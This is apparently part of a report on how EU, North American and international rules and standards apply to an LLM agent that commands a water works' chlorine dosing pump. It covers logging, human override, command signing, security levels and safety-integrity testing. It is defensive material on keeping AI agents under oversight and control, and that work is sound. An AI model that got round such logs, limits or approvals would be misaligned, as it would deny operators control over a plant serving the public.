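A company that breaches the AI Act's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A separate rule covers safety components of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some lifts and pressure equipment.

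It is unclear whether the chlorine agent is a safety component. The definition adopted in 2024 includes a component whose failure endangers people's health, and a dosing error can do that. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment and aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. Dosing is part of the works' normal operation, which suggests that the agent is not a safety component. An AI system that read the second analyser and decided when to cut the pump's power almost certainly would be.

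The works would be wise to assume that its agent is high-risk, because the duties overlap with controls it needs anyway:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act doesn't list the fields for infrastructure AI, so a log could comply without containing the text that the agent read. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, much less than the three years in Sharif's draft.
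- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. They don't have to approve each command.
- **Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must resist errors and manipulation. Backup plans can help to meet this duty, but the Article doesn't specify signatures or any other method for authenticating commands.

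A plant that builds its own agent can be both provider and user. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of becoming aware of it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The table includes the two laws for manufacturers described next.

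| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

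During the delay, the NIS2 Directive still requires EU countries to make larger water suppliers manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they use AI.

### What the EU asks of equipment makers

The Machinery Regulation has the rule most like an action allowlist. If a control system has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, the manufacturer must ensure that the system can't make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machine at any time. It is less clear whether this rule covers a model that stops learning before it enters service, as many LLMs do.

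Connecting a remote device to a machine must also not lead to a hazardous situation, and this requirement applies to a new dosing pump whatever kind of AI commands it. The pump's manufacturer therefore has to consider what a bad remote command could do. A physical limit of 4 L/h would be one way to reduce the danger.

The regulation also requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for a year, and records of changes to safety software for five years. The legal purpose of these records is to show a national authority that the machine complies, so they might not contain what an accident investigator needs.

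The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software or a network connection. It requires manufacturers to protect commands, data, programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised. Manufacturers can choose the method according to the risk, and signing is an obvious option. The Act also requires access control and the ability to record access and changes.

Both laws mainly affect new equipment. A controller sold before the dates above can usually stay in service unless somebody modifies it substantially. A PLC that accepts plain Modbus could therefore remain in use after all these deadlines, so the works will still need its gateway.

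### The North American grid and US water utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a violation can cost more than a million dollars a day. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards have no separate rules for AI, so an AI agent falls under the rules for other software and connections.

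For the more important control systems, operators must block any network connection they have no reason to allow. They must log successful and failed log-ins and normally keep those records for 90 days. A person who connects remotely must go through an intermediate computer and use more than one proof of identity. These rules define remote access as access that a person initiates, and they exclude routine communication between systems. An LLM agent that decides when to connect doesn't fit either description well. A cautious operator would still route the agent's connections through the intermediate computer.

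One of NERC's binding standards requires operators to protect monitoring data sent between control centres. It doesn't cover commands sent from a control centre to a substation, so an operator could comply with it without signing the command that opens a breaker. NERC's white paper *Zero Trust For Electric OT* discusses further controls that operators can adopt voluntarily.

NERC's operating rules come closest to requiring a consequence check. Transmission operators must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. An AI agent could send many commands between assessments, so these assessments don't replace a check before each command.

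The law behind these standards excludes local distribution. US counterparts of the three Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 would therefore be largely outside them.

Water utilities have even fewer federal duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computers and automated equipment, but lets them choose their own controls. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to states' routine inspections, then withdrew the plan after a legal challenge.

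### What IEC 62443 asks for

IEC 62443 is the main family of international standards for industrial cybersecurity. It is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. Part 3-3, from 2013, sets requirements at four security levels, each adding to the one before. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

| Level | Identity | Use control | Integrity and audit |
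|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People log in | The system enforces people's permissions | Basic protection of messages, and records of security events |
| 2 | Each person has an individual identity, and programs identify themselves | Permissions also cover programs | Protection of the log against changes |
| 3 | Each program has a unique identity | A supervisor can override permissions when necessary | Cryptographic protection of messages, and proof of which person took an action |
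| 4 | People use more than one proof of identity on every network | Two people approve actions with serious consequences | Proof of which program took an action, and write-once log storage |

At level 1 and above, the system must also check the form and content of any input that directly affects the process. This requirement could justify the pump's range, although the standard doesn't set limits for any particular process.

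Level 3 requires the works to be able to prove that a person such as Ortiz changed a setting, but only level 4 requires the same proof for a program such as agent-east. Few water works would pay for the whole of level 4, but they can still adopt that one requirement for the agent, whose signature on each command already provides most of the proof.

### AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the reliability of electronic safety functions. The 2010 edition of its software part lists AI as a technique for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1, the lowest safety level, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. An engineer can still use AI at those higher levels but has to justify it to the assessor. The entry predates modern language models and gives little guidance on assessing them.

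The standard's targets show why such a justification would be difficult. At SIL 2, a safety function that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. Suppose a team tried to show this by testing alone. To be 95% confident, it would need *n* tests without a failure, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 299. For SIL 3, where the limit is 1 in 1,000, *n* rises to about 3,000. The tests must also be independent and resemble real emergencies, and a new version of the model would need new tests. A second analyser wired to a switch is much easier to assess, because engineers know how its few parts fail.

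ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, considers AI and functional safety in more detail. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II can't fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III has no known set of methods that would be sufficient.

The report also classifies AI by whether it is part of a safety function, helps engineers to develop one, affects one from outside, or has no effect on one. The chlorine agent seems to belong in the last group, because the second analyser works independently. But if the agent's mistakes often trigger the cut-off, the agent is affecting the safety system from outside, and the safety assessment should include it. The report gives only guidance; the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to set requirements.

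### Do existing standards suffice?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standard divides a plant into zones and allows only approved connections, called conduits, between them. The zone boundary blocks an AI feature inside a controller from contacting an outside server. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controls, likewise says AI doesn't fundamentally change how a plant should manage cybersecurity.

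Reynolds is probably right about AI that has no reason to communicate outside its zone, but the water works has approved its agent's connection to the pump. A zone boundary can establish that the gateway may write to the PLC, but not whether anyone wanted the pump set to 3.5 L/h. In the same article, Mike Carr of Xona Systems, which sells secure remote access, wants AI tools to have no direct access to production equipment and a person to approve the changes they recommend. That would prevent most of these problems, but the agent would no longer control the pump directly.

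Two of the Internet-Drafts described earlier, one by Morrison and Whiteside and one by Schrock, would instead have a command carry its own proof of authority, such as a signed grant or an approval receipt. This could show who had allowed the agent to act, which an ordinary access permission doesn't. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop wanted stronger management of agents' credentials and permissions, and ways to contain an agent based on what it has authority to do. CISA adds that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business systems, so they don't settle the question for OT either.

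Existing OT standards seem sufficient for the agent's routine adjustments, as long as the works treats the agent as a separate user and adds its own dose limits. Restarting the pump after a repair is a stronger case for separate proof, because the agent's general permission doesn't show that the technician has finished. The works could require an approval receipt for that command without waiting for a standard.
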